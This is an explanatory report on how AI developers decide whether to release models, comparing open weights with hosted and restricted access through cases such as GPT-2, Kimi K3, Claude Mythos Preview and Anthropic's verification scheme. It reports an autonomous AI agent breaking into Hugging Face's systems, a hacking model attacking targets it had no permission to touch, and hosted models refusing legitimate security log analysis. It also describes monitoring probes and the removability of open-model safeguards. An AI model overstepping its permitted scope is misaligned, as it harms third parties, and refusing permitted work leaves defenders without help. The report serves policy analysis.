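# Deciding whether to release an AI model: open weights, published algorithms, restricted access and public safety

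## What is being decided, and who bears the consequences

An organisation that has trained an AI model must decide who may use it, in what form and when. It can keep the model for its own staff, sell access to it through a website, give it to a few approved customers, or put it on the internet for anyone to copy. It must also decide how much to publish about the way it built the model. Developers mostly make these choices alone, though much of the benefit and harm reaches people who had no say in them.

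The choice is hard because people can often use the same ability for opposite purposes. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix them or an extortionist break in.

### What a developer has to give away

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, a computer works through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking anyone.

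A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes what happens when a developer publishes that file. Other people can customise the model, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. The developer can no longer control or see what users do with it. Users can run the model on their own machines, so a clinic can use it without sending its records elsewhere. Fine-tuning takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch, which helps someone adapting a model to a neglected language as much as someone removing its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harm, such as trained refusals.

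The training code is the software that produced the weights, and the training data are the examples it ran on. Algorithms are the methods behind both: the network's design, the procedure for adjusting the weights, and the recipe for preparing the data. Developers usually describe them in a technical paper, if at all. A reader of the paper still needs data and computing power before they can run anything, and the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. But a well-funded rival can use the paper to build its own model, and perhaps improve on the original.

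Hosted access gives users only the model's answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send them. The developer can log requests, filter answers, limit usage, close accounts or switch the model off.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", but most do not qualify, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because their developers withhold the training code or data, and some attach licences that restrict use. For example, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as open-source. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights, a technical report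 and parts of its infrastructure software. But the company withheld the training datasets, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes, so nobody outside it can rebuild the model from scratch.

### From internal use to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual classification of release options. It places systems announced between 2018 and 2022 on a gradient of six levels.

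| Release option | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps | Early example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know the model exists | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | A little more at each step | Whatever it has not yet released | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted access through an app | Enter requests and read the results | The weights, and the power to monitor or end use | Midjourney |
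| Hosted access through an API | Build other software on the model, sometimes fine-tune it | The same, with limits on volume | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and copy the model | Other parts, such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, and study or reuse the data and code | No technical control | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Outsiders can audit systems lower in the table more thoroughly, but the developer can do less about misuse. Bengio and colleagues use a more detailed version with seven levels. It separates APIs that allow fine-tuning from those that do not, and open releases with licence restrictions from those without.

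Staged release describes timing, while the other rows in the list describe form. A developer can widen hosted access in steps, or publish small models first and large ones later. A developer can also restrict access to people or organisations it has approved. This works tolerably well for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw access. It works badly for downloads, because an approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague and the developer will probably never know. Weights can leak even while a model is only hosted. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and meant to publish the weights afterwards, but Solaiman records that they leaked 12 days into the hosted phase.

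### Available and accessible

A list of release options doesn't show whether people can use what they receive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, which is whether a developer has released some part of a system, from accessibility, which is whether a given person can use it. It divides accessibility into three parts: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the ability to fine-tune) and utility (whether the model performs well at what the person needs, for instance in their language).

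By their figures for early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own premises took at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, even at reduced numerical precision. The chips alone cost about $200,000. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of a newer chip. Yet a small model derived from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 ran on a personal computer.

The gap is much wider for Kimi K3. Moonshot opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The release drew attention because K3 scored close to the leading closed models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running it on a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models run on. At about $25,000 each, the early-2025 price of an H100, 64 accelerators would cost $1.6 million, not including servers or electricity.

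The recommendation is about efficiency and is not a hard minimum. Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights of roughly four bits each. If the whole model is stored that way, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about eighteen 80-gigabyte chips and leave none for running the model. A cloud company, a large criminal enterprise or a state could easily obtain that much hardware, though a small hospital or a university department still could not. Organisations with the hardware did not have to wait for tools, because LMSYS had software for running K3 and training it further ready on the day the weights were released.

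People without the hardware to run the model can pay to use it through a hosted service. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input (a token is a fragment of a word) and $15 per million tokens of output, and any firm with the hardware can offer its own service. Users of these services can use the model's capabilities but don't control the model, while the firm hosting the weights can choose which safeguards to keep or remove. The hardware barrier therefore mainly limits who can alter the model and who can run it unobserved. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly expect the risk of misuse from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can afford to serve and fine-tune them. This holds only as long as nobody produces a small derivative that keeps the dangerous ability.

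A closed model can be more accessible than an open one. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) observed that a closed model with a simple interface can reach a mass audience, including bad actors, and gave the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 after using ChatGPT. Keeping the weights secret lets a developer monitor dangerous users and cut them off, but does not prevent them from getting access in the first place.

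### Effects on people outside the decision

Economists call the benefits and harms of a decision to people who took no part in it externalities. Decisions about releasing AI models produce both.

Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public library of AI models, benefited from another company's decision to release a model, a decision in which it had no part. In July 2026, its security team wanted AI help sorting through more than 17,000 recorded actions by an autonomous AI agent that had broken into parts of its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that the team first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The models refused because the logs contained real attack commands, which the safeguards treated as a hacking attempt. The team finished the job on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, so the evidence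 stayed inside the company. How much Hugging Face benefited is uncertain, since nobody ran the same logs through a hosted model with the refusals lifted.

Solaiman and colleagues cite deepfake apps as an example of harm. The app makers added a simple interface to image-generating models, and users, some of them minors, made nonconsensual sexual images of other people, including children. The victims were not customers of the app makers or the model developers.

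Keeping a model in-house does not rule out harm to outsiders either. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which Commey also describes, and identified the main driver as an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards and had not released to anybody.

In Commey's model of this incentive problem, a private laboratory chooses the option that maximizes U = π − χJ, where π is its profit under that option, J is the total harm to society (with later harm counting for less) and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears. If χ is 0.05, a harm of $100 million counts as a $5 million cost in its decision. A company that gains from having its model become the industry standard may therefore publish too freely, because others bear the harm from misuse. A company that relies on subscriptions may instead hold back too much, because the loss to defenders who go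 without the model also falls on others.

### Publication runs one way

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back afterwards. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, which itself publishes open weights, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject.

An open model is hard to recall because people can copy its files. Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub can delete a model from its pages, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central host to receive a takedown request. Very large models are a partial exception because their users tend to rely on commercial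 data centres, which NTIA considers relevant to how well legal takedowns can work. A court order might therefore be more effective against K3 than against a model that fits on a laptop. Flaws in an open model are also hard to repair, because its publisher can only issue a new version and hope people switch, whereas the host of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once.

A closed model may not stay closed, because staff can leak its weights and intruders can steal them. Bengio and colleagues, however, knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025. A developer cannot recall released weights, but that does not always make waiting the better choice, because delay also causes losses that nobody can recover. For example, a defender who gets a model in April cannot use it to stop a break-in in March. Waiting is most valuable when the developer expects to learn something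 in the meantime that could change its decision.

### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Given a few tries, it could write several coherent paragraphs on most subjects. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work.

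Researchers were used to sharing their models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described academics' reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI was after publicity.

OpenAI then widened access in steps. It published a medium-sized version in May and a larger one, with 774 million parameters, in August. Meanwhile, it gave outside partners the full model to study. It released the full weights on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement (Synced, 2019).

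The partners' work confirmed some of the fears about GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, short of the 99.9% or more that the company thought a working system would need.

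Other results favoured release. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to publish. This was an early example of reasoning by marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. The company had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, also cites the useful applications people had found for the smaller versions as a reason to publish.

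The absence of misuse is limited evidence, because the public had only the smaller versions during all of those months and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The delay may not have held back capable groups for long. By August, more than five had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its timetable, saying it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

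## The case for releasing weights openly by default

Many companies and researchers think a developer should publish a model's weights unless it has a specific reason to withhold them. Publishing the weights lets far more people study, adapt and keep the model, and supporters expect this to make AI safer. In July 2026 a large part of the technology industry endorsed a version of this argument.

### The July 2026 letter

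On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share a letter to US policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The original version had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to fund shared datasets and computing power. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had unveiled its Kimi K3 model eight days earlier, and officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese models. The signatories mentioned neither China nor Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

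OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first companies to sign a letter supporting open weights. All the model developers that first signed it already published weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and a later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic never signed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights widen access and competition but may well make safeguards harder to build and help attackers more than defenders. The letter did not commit signatories to publish anything, so OpenAI and Google could support it and keep selling access to closed models.

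The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and nobody can easily trace altered copies. They reply that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so the people protecting computer systems need models of similar ability to rehearse attacks and find weak points. They also argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a large community can examine an open model, find its faults and build protections for it. They conclude that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

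Most of the signatories also stand to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Tom's Hardware observes that companies that run open models on their own machines are especially good customers because, unlike Google and Amazon, they have no in-house chips to use instead. Replit, which sells coding tools built on other companies' models, would pay less for those models. OpenAI's interest is less obvious, but *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that the company fears a government that decides which models companies may offer.

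Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it makes its money by selling access to closed models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect that business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). These interests don't make either side's claims false. But a chipmaker would bear very little of the harm if criminals misused an open model, which is the incentive problem that Commey's χ describes.

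### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to put the claim about defenders into practice. The alliance began with nearly 40 companies and had more than 120 members by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance has since become a project of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after much of the world's open-source software.

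Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main example is Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 after closed models had refused the work. Alliance members also contribute software, including Hugging Face's weight file format that cannot carry hidden code and Microsoft's system in which several AI agents look for exploitable bugs and debate whether they are real. The Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes its proposal for a confidential exchange for reports of AI incidents and near misses. The exchange's staff would warn the affected parties and turn recurring failures into shared controls.

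Much of this would help even if no one published another model. A company can report a near miss with a closed model, and a bug-finding system can use one. Nvidia itself argues that security depends on everything around a model, such as permissions and logs, and that the world needs both open and closed models. This is a stronger argument for open security tools than for open weights.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the Alliance at its launch, and Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, found no stated reason. All three do belong to another industry coalition in which competitors work together on security, whose founding SiliconANGLE covered in *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). Muncaster also quotes Gene Moody of the security company Action1, who doubted that the Alliance would achieve much.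 Moody said that once a model runs on somebody's own machine, its safety controls are "just another layer of software", which a skilled user can remove.

Moody's point shows that the letter's claim about safeguards is ambiguous. Open weights help researchers learn how to build safeguards but also make those safeguards harder to keep in place.

### How openness could improve safety

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety argument in more detail. It reports on the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Columbia University and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, held in San Francisco in November 2024. In 2023, the two organisations had coordinated a letter with more than 1,800 signatories that called openness "an antidote not a poison".

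The participants treated safety as a property of a whole system in a particular setting. An error that does little harm in a classroom can injure a patient in a hospital. The people who build the hospital's system therefore need to inspect the model, choose its filters and keep it from changing without warning, all of which is easier when they hold the weights.

François and colleagues give an example of how closed access limits outside scrutiny. A safety filter typically scores each text and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones. A tester who can see the scores can try every threshold and plot precision (the share of blocked texts that are harmful) against recall (the share of harmful texts that are blocked). The area under that curve is a standard measure of a filter's quality. Some commercial services, including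 GPT-4's, did not return the scores, so testers could not calculate this area.

Some safety research has to examine a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of tools for its open-weight model Gemma 2. A researcher runs a sentence through the model, records the activity in one of its layers, and uses Gemma Scope to separate that activity into features, many of which seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. The researcher can then check which features are active when the model gives a false or dangerous answer. In related work on representation engineering, which reads and adjusts a model's internal activity, researchers improved results on a standard truthfulness test by 18%.

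The convening's paper, like the July letter, also appeals to the history of open-source software. It cites the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which reported a general consensus among security experts that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway. The comparison is limited because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer can read a faulty line of code and correct it.

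The convening's scope was also narrow. Its working groups concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, because much of the present harm comes from careless use, as when transcription software put invented treatments into patients' records. They left expert attackers for later work, so their conclusions provide little evidence about whether openness helps against a capable group that wants to build a biological weapon.

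They also found that open development had left large gaps. Anyone could have filled them, but no one was required to. No open benchmark was designed specifically to test models for child safety, and most of the filters they compared worked only in English.

### Privacy, prices and power

The remaining benefits have less to do with safety. The simplest is privacy, because people can run an open model on their own machines. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, lists sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing among the professional uses that depend on open models. Local models also work without an internet connection, and they can make closed models more private. François and colleagues describe a system called PAPILLON, in which an open model on the user's machine rewrites a question to leave out private details before sending it to a stronger hosted model.

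Open weights lower prices because rival firms can host the same model, so none of them can charge much more than the others. Developers of closed models then have to justify charging more. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that companies would welcome it. Huang said in early 2026 that open models already generated one in every four tokens.

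Low prices make it less clear who will pay for training. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because they give their main product away. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. If open models need subsidies on that scale, taxpayers would pay part of the cost of cheaper AI.

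Supplier independence became a practical concern in June 2026. After a dispute over a security vulnerability, the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Customers who had built products on those models could do nothing. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks the episode gave the letter's signatories good reason to worry about government limits on open models too. A downloaded model keeps running whatever happens to its developer, though a government can still forbid businesses to use it.

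Ordinary product decisions cause smaller losses of the same kind. When a developer retires an old version of a hosted model, nobody can repeat the experiments that researchers ran on it.

Supporters also argue that open weights spread power over AI more widely. If only three or four companies control the best models, they decide what everyone else may do with those models and how much it costs. NTIA concluded in 2024 that open weights help organisations with fewer resources take part in AI development and shift some control of the market away from a few large developers.

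But publishing weights spreads only some kinds of power. Only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and most of the capable open ones come from China, as Hedlin notes. The July letter's signatories promise both a wider spread of AI and continued American leadership, which can conflict. Openness also doesn't always remove what they call "single points of failure". Tse and colleagues warn that if thousands of products rely on the same few open models, one flaw can make them all fail at once.

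### What other forms of access can provide

Developers can also provide these benefits without publishing weights. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) measured the difference that open weights make to research. They reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open models, found about 250 in which the researchers needed the weights, and compared these with 137 papers that used closed models.

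They sorted the work into eight uses. Five were possible only with the weights: training a model further on large amounts of general text, compressing it, combining it with other models, altering its structure, and measuring how it runs on different hardware. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly required the weights. Some hosted services let customers fine-tune, but customers can't freely change the training method or see much of what happens inside the model. Only prompting (giving the model inputs and studying its outputs) worked equally well without the weights, and nearly all the research on closed models used it.

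Part of this gap comes from developers' commercial choices. Miller and colleagues point out that developers could offer researchers much deeper hosted access but worry about exposing trade secrets and losing revenue. NTIA mentions that a developer could also give the weights only to vetted researchers. The table makes the same comparison for the other benefits.

| Benefit | What a developer can offer without publishing weights | What users still lack |
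|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Hosted testing, with output scores | Freedom to test without the developer's permission |
| Safety research | Flexible hosted fine-tuning; weights for vetted researchers | Access for researchers whom the developer does not approve |
| Privacy and local use | Contracts that limit what the host may keep; private copies for some customers | Local use for everyone else |
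| Competition | Lower prices, if rival closed models exist | Rival hosts for the same model |
| Supplier independence | Long contracts and notice before a model's retirement | A copy that keeps running if the service stops |
| Less concentrated power | Cheap access for many people | The ability to change the model without asking |

Scrutiny and safety research are therefore the easiest benefits to obtain without publishing weights, provided that developers cooperate. François and colleagues cite a study that examined a hosted system from outside and found that Perspective API, Google's filter for abusive comments, overrated the toxicity of German text. The economic and political benefits depend much more on publication, because they come from users no longer needing the developer's consent.

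### Whether the benefits justify a particular release

Tse and colleagues list most of these benefits and call them substantial, but add that the benefits do not determine whether a developer should publish any specific frontier model. This is the main objection to openness by default, and a strong one. Many open models already exist, and the developer is deciding whether to add one more. If a hospital can already run GLM 5.2 privately, it gains from a stronger open model only the improvement over GLM 5.2. The developer has to weigh that improvement against the danger the new model adds.

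Researchers plainly get a great deal from open models, but most of the benefit so far has come from small or old ones. Most of the models in Miller and colleagues' sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, against K3's 2.8 trillion, and GPT-2 alone accounted for 49 of the papers that needed weights. A developer could publish models like these while holding back its most dangerous one. Small models are less useful, however, for studying abilities that only the largest have.

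Supporters can reply that they are defending a default, which allows exceptions. The July letter's signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would require anyone who wants to restrict a model to show that it is dangerous. That requirement is reasonable for most models, and even Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It works badly for the few that might help someone kill thousands of people. If the proof has to be actual misuse, it will arrive after the weights are out and nobody can recall them. Nvidia called for "rigorous evaluation" alongside openness when it announced the Alliance, and a default that depended on testing before release would avoid most of this problem.

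Hedlin replies instead that if American developers stop publishing weights, people around the world will download Chinese models, some of them perhaps more dangerous. Hedlin would rather have American laboratories develop ways to remove dangerous abilities before release, along with safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and then share these methods with China. This is a reason for a country to support open models, but it does not oblige a company to publish its most dangerous one, since the company could contribute just as well with a safer model that people want to use.

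## The case for keeping dangerous models under the developer's control

A company that considers a model too dangerous to publish can still offer hosted access to approved customers. Anthropic and OpenAI now handle their strongest hacking models this way. Supporters of this approach accept that most models can be open, but think a few should stay under their developer's control, at least for a time.

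### The argument from 2022 to 2026

Toby Shevlane named this approach "structured access" in a 2022 book chapter. Until then, people had mostly argued about which information to publish, such as code or weights. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use without having a copy. The developer has to limit what users can do and stop them from altering the model to get round those limits. Both are far easier when the model runs on the developer's servers, because users never have the file they would need to alter.

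Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, applied similar reasoning to the most powerful models. They accepted that openness had done much more good than harm for most software and most AI, but they expected some near-future models to carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They argued that developers should not open-source those models, "at least not initially". Their conclusion depended on a forecast, because the models did not yet exist.

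By July 2026 such models did exist, at least for hacking. Dario Amodei replied that month to the industry letter on open weights in a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposes banning open-weight models, arguing that if the US government stopped American businesses from using Chinese ones, criminals would keep using them. He instead wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as intended. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

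Amodei also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both measures are mainly meant to limit the Chinese government's power, and would matter even if every Chinese model were closed.

Biology is his main example of a field where wide access could favour attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He writes that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production.

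If Amodei is right about biology, delaying a model's release by a few months would do little to protect people from biological threats. That is often enough time for a software company to fix a flaw, but not to vaccinate a population. His argument therefore supports keeping a model with dangerous biological abilities closed for years, until defences exist or somebody finds a way to remove those abilities. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one possible way to make open models safer.

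He says testing should settle such questions, but it can settle only some of them. A test can show whether a model helps someone make a virus, but not how fast governments would respond to an outbreak. Later models also seem to pose most of the danger. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released its strongest model to everyone, though with "substantial uncertainty". The company restricted that model because of what it could do to software.

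### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. A badly configured website had already leaked part of the news in a draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning that upcoming models would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

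Hacking with such a model involves two skills. The first is finding a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. The second is building an exploit, a working attack that uses it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic described three that the maintainers had already repaired:

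- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine when the model combined them.

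Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos Preview, gives test results for both skills. In the CyberGym test, a model must reproduce a known flaw in real software from a rough description of it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

The improvement in building exploits was larger. Opus 4.6 had earlier turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this task into a test, giving each model five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes, and Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. But almost every success used the same two bugs, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain an attack. When Anthropic removed the two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across the two versions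 of the test, it used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

Outside testers had the model attack a simulated company network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It was the first model to complete the attack, but the network had no active defences. The model failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

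Anthropic said it restricted access because attackers could use the same abilities if the model were open to everyone. It expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to reach this level soon, and wanted the owners of important software to find and fix flaws before then. It also had no safeguards it trusted to block the most dangerous outputs. Its safety policy did not require the restriction.

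Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to the model. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, and the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated another $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, over eight times what Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.

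On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months.

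### Was the danger overstated?

The evidence for Mythos Preview's abilities came largely from Anthropic, which stood to gain from being known for the most powerful model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to build exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

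Anthropic's own tests fit that verdict. The CyberGym score rose by a useful but unremarkable 16 percentage points, while attempts to build exploits for a version of the browser that was easier to attack went from almost never working to working most of the time.

This finding supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the model from the public more than its decision to give Glasswing's partners access. Attackers need exploits, so a jump in the ability to build them is a good reason to keep the model from the public. Defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, though they also use exploits to show which flaws are urgent. If older public models could find many of the same flaws, access to Mythos Preview gave Glasswing's partners less of an advantage than the announcement suggested.

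### The public version

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards robust enough to release a model of this class to everyone. On 9 June it put such a model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, was for approved users.

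The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic had said on 2 June that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and with Fable 5 it gave up much of the precision. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that it was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might also go to the weaker model. Four months later, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described its public models as blocking "most cyber work".

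So the public got a powerful general-purpose model two months after Anthropic announced one it would not sell, but could not use it for most security work. OpenAI took a similar approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), it delayed its Astra model in August after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities, then launched it in September. Customers without special approval get Astra with its standard safeguards.

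Both companies now mainly limit who can use a model with fewer safeguards. Anyone who can defeat the safeguards on the public version gets much of what the restriction was meant to withhold. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public altogether avoided this weakness, but it also denied the public the model's help with medicine, law or ordinary programming.

### How restricted access works

Hospitals hire penetration testing firms to break into their computer systems and report the weak points. Claude's public version refuses much of this work. To get fewer refusals, a firm can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which replaced Glasswing and an earlier scheme in October 2026.

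According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the firm first proves its identity by supplying its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The firm then shows that it does security work. A recent public credit for discovering a flaw is enough. A small firm without one can instead show that it has existed for a year, employs at least two testers with recognised certificates, and has a recent report or client reference.

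The firm must also state that it protects its own accounts. Staff need background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins, because a criminal who stole an approved account would get the model with its safeguards loosened. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. After approval, an administrator gives access to up to 75 named staff.

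Approval covers work on the firm's own systems. The firm needs a second approval to serve hospitals, which receive finished reports but never use the model themselves. Everyone is barred from some activities, including extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic.

Anthropic keeps records of approved users' activity to check for misuse. For Mythos Preview, it used probes, small detectors that monitor a model's internal activity, and sorted the uses they detected into three groups. Building a computer worm was prohibited, since hardly anyone has a harmless reason to do it. Developing exploits was high-risk dual use, and looking for vulnerabilities was ordinary dual use. During Glasswing, the probes only raised alerts, because Anthropic did not want to interrupt partners it had vetted. For public models, it planned to block prohibited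 uses and most high-risk dual uses.

If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion".

However, vetting customers does not make the model reliable. After its own agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a hard hacking task alongside easy targets it has no permission to attack. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had offered to approved customers since August, attacked the forbidden targets in 5.51% of runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, did so in 0.07% of runs, and in none when it was also given safety instructions. An honest customer who ran the older model thousands of times could therefore have harmed a third party by accident.

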